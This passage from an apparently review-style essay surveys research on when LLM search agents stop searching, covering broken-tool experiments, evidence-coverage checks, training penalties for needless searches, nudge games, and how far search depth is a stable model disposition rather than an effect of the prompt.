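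The figure can rise without over-search because it also includes the tokens a model uses for reasoning. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its figure rose from 517 to 1,492, but the model may have thought longer without searching more. Extra searches may also be worthwhile if a right answer matters enough, and the researchers accept that a medical question can justify more searching than casual conversation.

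Stronger evidence comes from varying the number of searches that o4-mini could make:

| Maximum searches | Accuracy, both kinds of question | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Raising the limit from three searches to 19 nearly doubled the cost, and accuracy fell slightly, so the increase was a waste no matter how much a right answer is worth.

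The researchers also cut search records short to find the fewest searches that would still have led to a correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, or about one unnecessary search for every four questions. This estimate relies on hindsight, since a model can't always determine whether its current answer is right. It also excludes every question the model got wrong.

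Search may make models worse at abstaining because documents mostly record what people know. Of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the documents indicated this, and 16% to 20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. The documents may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups contain different questions. For example, more documents may correct a false premise that is easy to recognise anyway. Adding ten documents per question that indicated there was no answer raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because searches seldom returned them. Telling models that they could abstain raised it to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

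Models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct answer when they searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia. They seem to have responded to poor results by searching again.

### Judging a source and leaving it

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied this response by deliberately breaking the search tool. Their agents answered questions that required two facts, which were contained in two paragraphs of a ten-paragraph collection. Each agent could take up to eight actions, including its answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection.

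The tool always failed in some runs and never failed in others. In still other runs, it recovered after one, two or three results, or broke from the third result onwards. An agent therefore couldn't do well in all these conditions by always giving up or always persisting.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question couldn't influence its search. Every model with recorded judgements called 97% to 100% of a broken tool's results useless. Most of them also usually recognised a paragraph that contained a needed fact as useful, so they weren't calling everything useless.

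The three models usually kept searching even after judging five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B reached that point on 292 questions and answered only one of them before its last action. Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284 before its last action. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of actions on 282 of 284 questions, although it was right on 114 of them when the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result.

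To test whether the agents kept searching because they expected it to help, the researchers asked three smaller models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) to estimate their chances if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering. Mistaken expectations therefore can't explain the behaviour of all three models.

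Zhang and colleagues needed a way to tell whether an agent stops because of the evidence or because of the time. Both useless results and elapsed steps increase as a search goes on, so they compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest judged useless, an earlier one useful).

If an agent that has seen four results answers 30% of the time when it judged all four useless, and 10% of the time when it judged the second one useful, its Δ is +0.20. An agent that always stops at the sixth action, or just before the deadline, has a Δ of zero. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful, which can be sensible. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of judging one more result useless while holding earlier useful evidence constant. In the smaller models, this lowered the probability of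 answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

The table gives Δ for the four open models with the ordinary prompt and with each change that the researchers made:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
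| Stated budget and price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Enforced stopping rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

### Telling the agent more

The agents may have thought they weren't allowed to answer without evidence, so the researchers told them they could answer from their own knowledge. This made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but without regard to the evidence. On 55% of questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result. Lack of permission had kept Qwen3-8B from answering sooner, but it doesn't explain why the agents ignored their own judgements.

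The ordinary prompt also didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the smaller models were told both and shown how many actions remained, they answered more often. But when a tool was permanently broken, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last possible action. Not knowing the limit explains why they had failed to answer at all, but not why they searched for so long.

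Doubling the budget from eight actions to sixteen moved the smaller models' median answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. This rules out the possibility that they had waited until the eighth action only because they needed about that many to lose confidence in the tool. They roughly doubled their searches on the broken tool but were no more successful. Qwen3-32B, which had usually answered around the sixth action, shifted by only one step, but still made 46% more tool calls for no gain.

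The smaller models waited for the deadline even when each search carried a penalty, so the original lack of a penalty can't fully explain why they didn't stop early. Zhang and colleagues deducted 0.05 points per search and gave one point for a correct answer, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The penalty for seven useless searches was 0.35 points, about twice what the smaller models could expect to earn by answering from memory. The penalty did lead Qwen3-32B to base its decision to stop partly on the evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of what it had found.

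Agents might know the price but not a sensible stopping rule, so the researchers put one in the prompt, telling agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed the rule, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Agents given the rule often didn't apply it, so not knowing one is at most part of the problem.

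The agents may have had trouble counting, so another condition showed them their latest judgement and current number of consecutive useless results, then required them to weigh continuing against answering. The smaller models still didn't stop in response to the count. Qwen2.5-7B got many more answers right, but mainly because it now stopped early regardless of the evidence.

Finally, an agent might reasonably have stayed with the tool because leaving it meant giving up on finding evidence. In a further test, agents also had a backup tool that worked properly but that the prompt described as slower and more expensive. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched at the first useless result, which was sensible. Δ reveals little about such early switches because it compares decisions only after at least three results. By the fourth action, however, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions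 and Qwen2.5-7B on 49%. Llama-3.1-8B got 5% of the questions right, compared with 50% when its main tool worked. The lack of an alternative can't explain why these two models stayed with the main tool.

### Enforcing the rule

In the last condition, the program that runs the agent applied the rule itself. After five consecutive useless judgements, it removed the search actions and left only the option to answer. The positive Δ follows from the design, so the more informative result is the share of questions that the models got right, averaged over the six patterns of failure and recovery:

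| Model | Ordinary prompt | Stated budget | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

The enforced rule helped every model, which rules out the possibility that the agents kept searching because they never had a correct answer to give. But it wasn't always better than stating the budget. Its main advantage was fewer searches. When the smaller models had 16 actions and a permanently broken tool, those with only a stated budget made 6.5 to 10.6 more tool calls per question than those under the rule.

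Some of the benefit came simply from making the agents answer. The researchers replaced the model's judgements with a random signal that marked results as useless equally often. The random signal produced about three quarters of the rule's gain for Qwen2.5-7B, half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. A crude detector that counted words shared by the question and the result did about as well as the model's judgements.

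The threshold of five also suits this experiment, in which a tool recovers after three failures at most. When the researchers let it recover after five failures, the rule made agents give up just too soon, lowering Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 14 compared with no rule.

Zhang and colleagues preregistered Δ as the main measure, repeated the main comparisons on 300 new questions, and got the same pattern. They also tried paragraphs that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. Agents recognised these as useless less reliably, and after judging five of them useless, they answered 2% to 23% of questions. The experiment didn't test other ways real tools fail, such as returning outdated information.

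Claude Sonnet 5, the only 2026 model tested, was a partial exception. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool never worked. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had been broken from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. Still, without the rule, the model ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule took effect.

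### Checking whether the evidence covers the question

The enforced rule determines when an agent gives up, but not when it has found enough evidence. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) adds an external check for whether the evidence is sufficient. Suppose an agent has to find out when a film's director was born. It needs one piece of evidence for who directed the film and another for that person's date of birth. After each search, a small language model compares every new sentence with each of these required claims and labels it a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops once every claim has a match.

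In Simon's terms, HALT gives the agent an aspiration level for evidence. Its quality depends on the list of claims. Roh and Han took some lists from the benchmarks' own annotations, which a real user wouldn't have, and had a model write others from the question alone.

They tested the check on three sets of multi-step questions with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024. Without it, the agent used all its permitted search rounds on 78% to 88% of questions. HALT cut the average number of rounds by 20% to 45% with the annotated claims and by 2% to 18% with generated claims. Accuracy was low to begin with and stayed about the same. On HotpotQA, which Zhang and colleagues also used, it was 30.6% without HALT and 29.7% with the annotated claims.

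The check adds processing because the small model must read every new sentence. HALT processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved, but it was still faster because a model reads text much more quickly than it writes it. In a timed test on 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47 seconds to 31 with annotated claims and to 41 with generated ones.

HALT also found the opposite problem in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. This model nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the set, it stopped before the evidence covered every claim. Roh and Han made it continue on these questions until the coverage check was satisfied or the rounds ran out, which doubled accuracy on the HotpotQA ones from 16% to 32%. Searching to the limit every time gave 31%, so the extra rounds after full coverage didn't improve accuracy. Over all questions, accuracy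 rose by 2.7 to 8.2 percentage points with annotated claims and by 2.8 to 7.1 with generated ones.

An agent that uses HALT still needs a separate rule for giving up. If a tool is broken, no evidence ever matches the claims, so the check never ends the search. Similarly, when Roh and Han replaced the small HotpotQA collections with the whole of Wikipedia, the agent found much less of what it needed, and the share of questions on which the check ended the search fell from 68% to 6%.

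### Penalising needless searches

Training can also build a stopping rule into the model. Search agents are often trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this teaches a model to over-search. By the fiftieth training step, their model searched on almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. Searching sometimes helps and never lowers the reward by itself, so this training does not discourage unnecessary searches.

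Charging a fixed penalty for each search seems an obvious solution. When Tang and colleagues tried it, the model gave up useful searches as well, and its performance collapsed after about 250 steps. SAAS instead penalises only the searches that the model doesn't need. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search are correct, the penalty is

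α × N,

where N is the number of searches and α sets the size of the penalty. If the model succeeds only with search, the penalty is

α × max(0, N − N_min),

where N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt. For example, if three correct attempts use two, three and five searches, they receive penalties for zero, one and three. Questions that fit neither case carry no penalty. An incorrect attempt isn't penalised for its searches either, so the model can't raise its reward by searching less and giving a wrong answer. The penalties begin only after the model has learned to use search. Applying them from the start lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%.

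The most accurate rival in the comparison was HiPRAG, another training method that discourages unnecessary searches. The results are averages over seven sets of questions, using Qwen2.5 models from 2024:

| Model size | Training method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 |
| 3B | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| 7B | HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| 7B | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |

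The loss was larger on Natural Questions, a set of single-step questions, than on average. SAAS scored 43.6% with the 3B model and 47.8% with the 7B model, while HiPRAG scored 52.5% and 56.0%. The 7B model trained with SAAS still searched on about 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory, although the share of its searches that came after it had enough evidence fell to 6%.

Tang and colleagues penalise only excessive search. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, argue that rewarding only final answers can also lead agents to stop too soon. During training, their system sends the agent messages to stop or to search once more, and gradually withdraws them. With the 3B model, leaving out these messages lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0%.

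### Too much search and too little

"Satisficer" and "maximiser" are poor labels for agents that stop early and agents that keep searching. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level would query a broken tool indefinitely, because nothing the tool returned would be good enough. The long searches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are therefore compatible with satisficing. But a satisficer should also stop once it has enough evidence, and Roh and Han's smaller agent often didn't.

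Qwen2.5-7B is even harder to classify, because neither "satisficer" nor "maximiser" describes all of its behaviour. With the broken tool, it often answered after a single useless result. But on the 122 questions where it persisted through five useless judgements, it answered before the last action only three times.

Qwen3-32B changed just as sharply when it could reason at length before acting. With the permanently broken tool, it mostly stopped over-searching and answered from memory on 97% of questions, up from 11%. But it began to under-search when the tool was going to recover after two failures, answering 47% of those questions before seeing any real result.

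The contrast between shops and question answering is less certain because the studies used different models. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page of a large shop, but it wasn't among the agents that Zhang and colleagues gave a broken search tool. Researchers would have to test the same model in both settings, with a stated penalty for each look, to find out whether it searches too little in one and too much in the other.

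## Does stopping behaviour belong to the model or to the prompt?

Stopping behaviour depends on both the model and the prompt, and nobody seems to have measured how much is due to each. Some models search more than others under the same conditions. But in a 2025 experiment in which models had to pay to look at options, one model searched about as much as people in one game and hardly at all in a similar one. When the game offered a default choice, most of the differences between models' earnings disappeared.

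A disposition is a tendency that persists across prompts, tasks and occasions and differs between models. For example, one agent might open twelve listings for a hotel and six for toothpaste, while another opens eight and two. The first agent can have a disposition to search widely even though it opens fewer listings for toothpaste, as long as it consistently opens more than the second. If that difference disappeared when the user wrote "Could you find me a hotel?" instead of "Find me a hotel", we would learn little about either model from it.

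The rewordings in such a test must leave the task unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Adding "quickly" to "Find me a hotel" changes the task, because it gives the agent a reason to stop sooner. Even changes that don't alter the task can affect a model. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews experiments in which models' answers changed with the format of the prompt, the order of its examples or the position of a fact.

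Separate test occasions are harder to define for a model than for a person. Rerunning the same prompt shows little about whether stopping behaviour is stable, as was true of the questionnaires. Testing the model again late in a long conversation is more demanding.

### How much of the difference comes from the model?

Suppose researchers measure the search depth of many models on several tasks, with several wordings of each prompt and several runs of each combination. They can then split the variance in the scores into components:

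- V(model) shows how much the models differ on average over all tasks and prompts.
- V(model × task) shows how much the differences between models change from task to task.
- V(model × prompt) shows how much those differences change from one wording to another.
- V(residual) is the variation that remains, such as random differences between runs.

With t tasks, p prompts and r runs of each combination, the share of the variance in the models' average scores that is due to the models themselves is

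V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × prompt)/p + V(residual)/(t × p × r)].

This is a generalisability coefficient, a form of reliability. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores in this study and their scores in another study of the same size with new tasks and new wordings.

In an invented example, the four variances are 4, 6, 5 and 10. With one task, one prompt and ten runs, the share is 4/(4 + 6 + 5 + 1), or .25. Other designs give very different results:

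| Tasks | Prompts | Runs per combination | Total runs per model | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .16 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | .25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | .27 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | .36 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 | .39 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 | .63 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 300 | .66 |

Thirty runs spread over six tasks and five prompts reveal far more about the models than a thousand runs of one prompt. Repeating one prompt only averages out the randomness between runs, so it can't show whether a model that searches widely for hotels also searches widely for laptops.

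The formula leaves out effects that are the same for every model. If a prompt wording makes every model open three more listings, their ranking doesn't change. The people in Baumann and colleagues' search task also kept roughly the same ranking.

The example also treats the tasks and prompts as samples from a larger set. A setting such as the temperature is fixed rather than sampled, so researchers have to repeat the study at other values to find out whether it matters. The example assumes that no model reacts to a particular wording only in a particular task. If some do, extra runs won't average that reaction away.

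*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, uses a formula of the same form to decide whether an audit needs more runs or more models, but it measures the prompt. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a simpler ratio, which divides the interaction between model and instrument by the sum of that interaction and the model's own component. When this ratio is near 1, the score describes a pairing of model and instrument rather than the model. The equivalent ratio in the invented example is 6/(6 + 4), or .60, for tasks and 5/(5 + 4), or .56, for prompts. The same paper warns that this ratio is meaningless until researchers know what value their method gives on data with no instrument effect.

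Real data can resemble the invented example. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to five models on four safety benchmarks, each run in four scaffolds, the programs that surround a model and control how it receives its task. The coefficient was .25, and the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance. Using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks is projected to raise the coefficient to .51. But the 95% interval for the .25 runs from 0 to .88, so five models were far too few to establish whether the differences between models persist across scaffolds and benchmarks. These were safety scores, and stopping behaviour may be more or less consistent.

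### Paying to look inside baskets

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game in which the player chooses one of several baskets, each holding a different mix of prizes. A table shows how many points each prize is worth but hides how many of each prize are in each basket. The player can uncover these numbers, usually losing 2 points for each one.

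For example, prize A may be worth 23 points and prize B 7 points. A basket with five of A and four of B is worth 143 points, and a player who has uncovered three cells, at two points each, scores 137. Prize values always add up to 30 and a basket holds five of each prize on average, so choosing at random earns about 150 points. Cherep and colleagues give the best possible average as about 184. A table with five prizes and five baskets has 25 cells, and uncovering them all deducts 50 points.

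The models, all from early 2025 or before, used tools to uncover a cell or select a basket. Cherep and colleagues compared them with people who had played the same games in an earlier study. In the ordinary version, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering anything. GPT-4o Mini uncovered far too many cells, often in multiples of five, as if it were opening whole rows or columns. Both did no better than random choice, GPT-3.5 Turbo because it had no information about the baskets and GPT-4o Mini because it spent too much on uncovering cells.

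In half of the games, the player could accept a default before uncovering anything. The default was the basket that would pay the most if all prizes were equally valuable, and the game said so. The table gives average earnings after costs:

| Player | No default offered | Default offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
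| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.6 | 175.6 |

The gap in earnings between the best and worst models was 20 points without a default and about 4 points with one. With a default, four models had identical averages, probably because they always took it at once. GPT-4o Mini, the model that searched most, was among them, so it apparently stopped searching altogether when a default was available.

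Cherep and colleagues call the models hypersensitive to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. That label is a little harsh for the default nudge, because the default carried useful information and always accepting it earned at least as much as people did.

Another nudge was harmful. Before the player had uncovered anything, the game recommended a basket and revealed its largest cell for free. People chose that basket 37% of the time, while the models chose it 62% to 99% of the time, and every model earned less than people did. When the recommendation came only after the player had chosen, people switched to it 34% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only 13% of the time, although it had followed the early recommendation more often than people had.

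A third nudge lowered the charge for uncovering one prize's cells from 3 points to 1. A sensible player should respond to this, because it changes how many points searching uses up. People did respond, but they held back when that prize was worth little, whereas the models took less account of the prize's value.

### The same model in three games

The games without nudges show how far each model's search depth carried over from one task to another. Cherep and colleagues compared the number of cells uncovered by each model and by people using D, the largest gap between the share of people and the share of a model's runs that uncovered a given number of cells or fewer. If 70% of people but only 20% of a model's runs uncover four cells or fewer, the gap at four cells is .50. D ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), but it doesn't show whether a model uncovered more or fewer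 cells than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini both scored above .70 in the first game, although one uncovered too few cells and the other too many.

| Model, ordinary prompt | Default game | Recommendation game | Price game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | .71 to .76 | .98 | .89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | .39 to .53 | .19 | .98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .42 | .17 | .16 |

Claude 3 Haiku uncovered about as many cells as people in the recommendation game and almost none in the price game. Each look deducted 3 points in the price game instead of 2, but the same deduction applied to people, so it alone can't explain the gap. Testing Claude 3 Haiku in only one game would have led to the wrong conclusion about its behaviour in the other.

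GPT-4o Mini comes closest to having a disposition, because it over-searched in every game. It still over-searched when Cherep and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, a request that did little to change most of the models' search patterns.

Adding records of twelve human games to the prompt had a larger effect. In the default game, it brought GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro closer to people. In the other two games, Gemini 1.5 Pro had been close to people without the examples, and adding them moved it away, to a D of at least .34. Every example came from a game in which the person had uncovered at least one cell, so the models may have copied an amount of searching that suited a different table.

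The experiment by Cherep and colleagues shows that search depth varies with the model, the game and the information in the prompt. It doesn't provide the numbers for the formula, because they didn't compare equivalent rewordings of the instructions and kept the temperature at 0.2.

### A preference that survived 19 prompts

The best evidence for stability comes from studies of decisions other than when to stop. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 360 people three standard psychological tasks. In one task, the player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards without knowing how many points each deck tends to win or lose. Two decks lose points in the long run. The other two, C and D, are equally good, but C has frequent small penalties and D has rare large ones.

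A preference between C and D can't be a mistake, because neither pays more. People drew from the two about equally often in the last ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose D 88% of the time and C 9%, while o4-mini chose C 80% of the time and D 15%. The researchers rotated the order of the options, so position on the list is unlikely to explain the difference.

They then checked whether GPT-4o, which leaned towards D (44% against 27%), would keep its preference under 19 variants of the task. They changed the temperature, multiplied the scores or added a constant, and turned the game into an economic or medical problem. They also told the model to play people of various ages and ethnicities, or someone who likes or dislikes risk. GPT-4o preferred D in all 19 variants.

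Its behaviour was nearly as stable in a betting task, where it had to guess which of two colours of box hid a coin. It consistently chose the more common colour, except in the economic and medical versions. In all versions, it barely adjusted its bets to the odds.

Li and colleagues ran these checks only on GPT-4o, ten times per variant. The checks show that one model kept its tendency, but a disposition also has to distinguish models. Nobody checked whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini would have stayed as far apart under the other prompts. The finding is also qualitative, so GPT-4o could have preferred D strongly under one prompt and slightly under another and still counted as unchanged. The patience test in *EconEvals* held up across 36 versions of its prompt, which is also encouraging, but neither test required a model to decide when to stop looking.

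### Two groups of models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared many more models, asking 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the gambles involved gains or losses, and whether the player had to give a reason. They also presented the odds either as stated probabilities or as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

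The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff and were nearly unaffected by order or framing. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were more affected by order, framing and the request for an explanation. Among the frontier models, choices correlated above .8 within each group and typically at about .6 or less between groups.

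Ge and colleagues compared differently trained versions of the same open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell into the conversational group, while its variant trained for mathematics fell into the reasoning group. Two other model families showed the same split. The researchers conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups, so training can apparently produce a tendency that persists across prompts.

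The tendency may be an ability rather than a preference, though. Suppose a player can take 30 points for certain or a 50% chance of 80. A model that calculates the gamble's average payoff, 40 points, will choose the gamble whichever option comes first. Its consistency shows that it can do the calculation and treats the average as the goal. In a search task with a stated cost, a reasoning model might likewise stop near the reservation value under any wording, but we couldn't infer from this how long it searches when the prompt doesn't state the cost.

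The groups also became less distinct when the prompt gave the odds as a history of payoffs. The frontier reasoning models changed only moderately, but most of the open models moved far from the payoff-maximising choice. All the results come from three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers chose partly because people tend not to follow the average payoff on them. Models within a group also behaved so similarly that little of the variance is specific to any single model.

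### What a persona can change

Assigning a persona can change a model's answers far more than switching models does. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both without a persona and with prompts to act as people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits. Each persona prompt had three equivalent versions.

In one of their two experiments, the models talked about their working day for 18 turns. At three points they filled in an ADHD questionnaire about themselves, and three language models rated the conversation without seeing the persona. (In a check on 20 shorter texts, such ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.) The variance in the scores came from these sources:

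| Source | Self-reports | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Differences between conversations | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Model | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Point in the conversation | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Remainder | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The study concerned ADHD traits and included no search task. Its percentages also depend on how different the researchers made the personas. Suppose the persona contributes a variance of 90 and everything else 10. If the personas were half as far apart, their variance would fall to a quarter, or 22.5, and their share of the total would fall from 90% to 69%. Personas ranging from "slightly thorough" to "fairly thorough" would explain much less of an agent's search depth than personas ranging from "impatient" to "obsessive".

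A small share for the model also doesn't mean that all the models acted alike. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues assumed that each model shifts every persona's score by the same amount. In their other experiment, which used single texts, the moderate persona scored 10.0 out of 36 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.6 with GPT 5.1, while the low persona scored near zero overall. A constant shift can't describe both results, so some of the differences between models must be counted elsewhere in the table.

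The persona's visible effect also faded between turns 6 and 18. Observer ratings of the high persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0, while the models' own scores barely changed (from 28.2 to 28.4). The ratings may have fallen because the topic drifted or because the raters judged longer texts differently. If the persona's effect did fade, its effect on search depth might also fade during a long task.

### Does a disposition have to resist the prompt?

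A model's tendency to stop early or late comes from training, but a sentence in the prompt may be enough to override it. One view is that the tendency can still be a disposition. People's habits come from upbringing and experience, yet they also yield to circumstances, as when a careful driver speeds to a hospital. An agent that normally compares many hotels should likewise book quickly when the user asks it to hurry. Following that instruction is not evidence against a disposition if the agent returns to long searches afterwards and still tends to search more than other agents given the same instruction.

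The opposing view is that a model has no default behaviour independent of its prompt. A person still behaves in some way without instructions, but a language model always continues text that somebody has chosen. Its seemingly natural behaviour may be a response to a developer's hidden instructions or to the program that runs it. In the large shop with sales techniques, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded once it had a verification tool. On this view, the claim that Sol stops early is incomplete without a description of the tools and the prompt.

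Both views fit the variance formula, which can treat the surrounding program as another condition to vary. They disagree about which changes a disposition should persist through. An instruction to hurry is a poor test because it changes what the user wants. A strict instruction can also hide a real difference between agents, since any agent that can follow instructions will open ten listings when told to open exactly ten. A change that gives no reason to search more or less is a better test. If such a change reverses the ranking of two models, neither has shown a disposition.

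Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 kept their position preferences even when instructed to ignore position, though a tendency can count as a disposition without being that resistant to instructions. By contrast, Qwen3-8B's persistence with a broken search tool depended partly on how it interpreted the rules, since it stopped sooner when told it could answer from memory.

### Looking for early settling inside the model

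If behaviour depends so much on the prompt, a model's internal states might show more directly when it has settled on an answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents, with up to 25 steps per run.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses to compute what comes next. Mehta and Datta recorded the hidden state at the end of the fourth step and compared it across the runs of a question. Their measure was cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b is

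(a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

and equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. They averaged it over all pairs of runs, then compared it with how much the total number of steps varied. For this they divided the standard deviation of the step counts by their mean. Two runs of 12 and 13 steps give 0.04, and two runs of 5 and 25 steps give 0.67.

Runs of the same question varied less when their hidden states were more similar, with a correlation of −.35 over 94 questions. The same relationship held for two other models and for Llama on another set of questions. Mehta and Datta call this similarity "representational commitment" because it suggests that the runs have settled on one course before they end.

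A simpler explanation is that the runs had retrieved the same documents. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variability better than the hidden states did (−.63), and controlling for it removed the link between hidden states and variability. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions (−.02).

Similar states don't show that the answer is right or that the agent settled too soon. Average similarity was .90 for questions the model usually got right and .93 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. To establish that the agent settled too soon, researchers would have to find evidence that should have changed its course and show that it failed to look for or use that evidence. Mehta and Datta accept this limit, although their title suggests otherwise.

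They also tested a prompt that told the agent, after three steps, to commit to a reasoning strategy. A control prompt added neutral text of the same length:

| Condition | Similarity of hidden states | Variability of step counts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | .922 | .112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | .979 | .132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | .995 | .095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the neutral text. Compared with no added text, the reduction was 15% and didn't remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The instruction didn't improve accuracy. The neutral text also made states more similar, but variability didn't fall and may have risen, so similar states can just mean that the runs contain the same words.

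The measure is useful in practice because three partial runs were enough to predict fairly well which questions would produce variable behaviour, and an operator could run those questions more times. But the measure compares runs of one model on one question with one prompt, so it concerns only the residual in the variance formula. A model that always searched once and one that always searched twenty times would both have zero variability.
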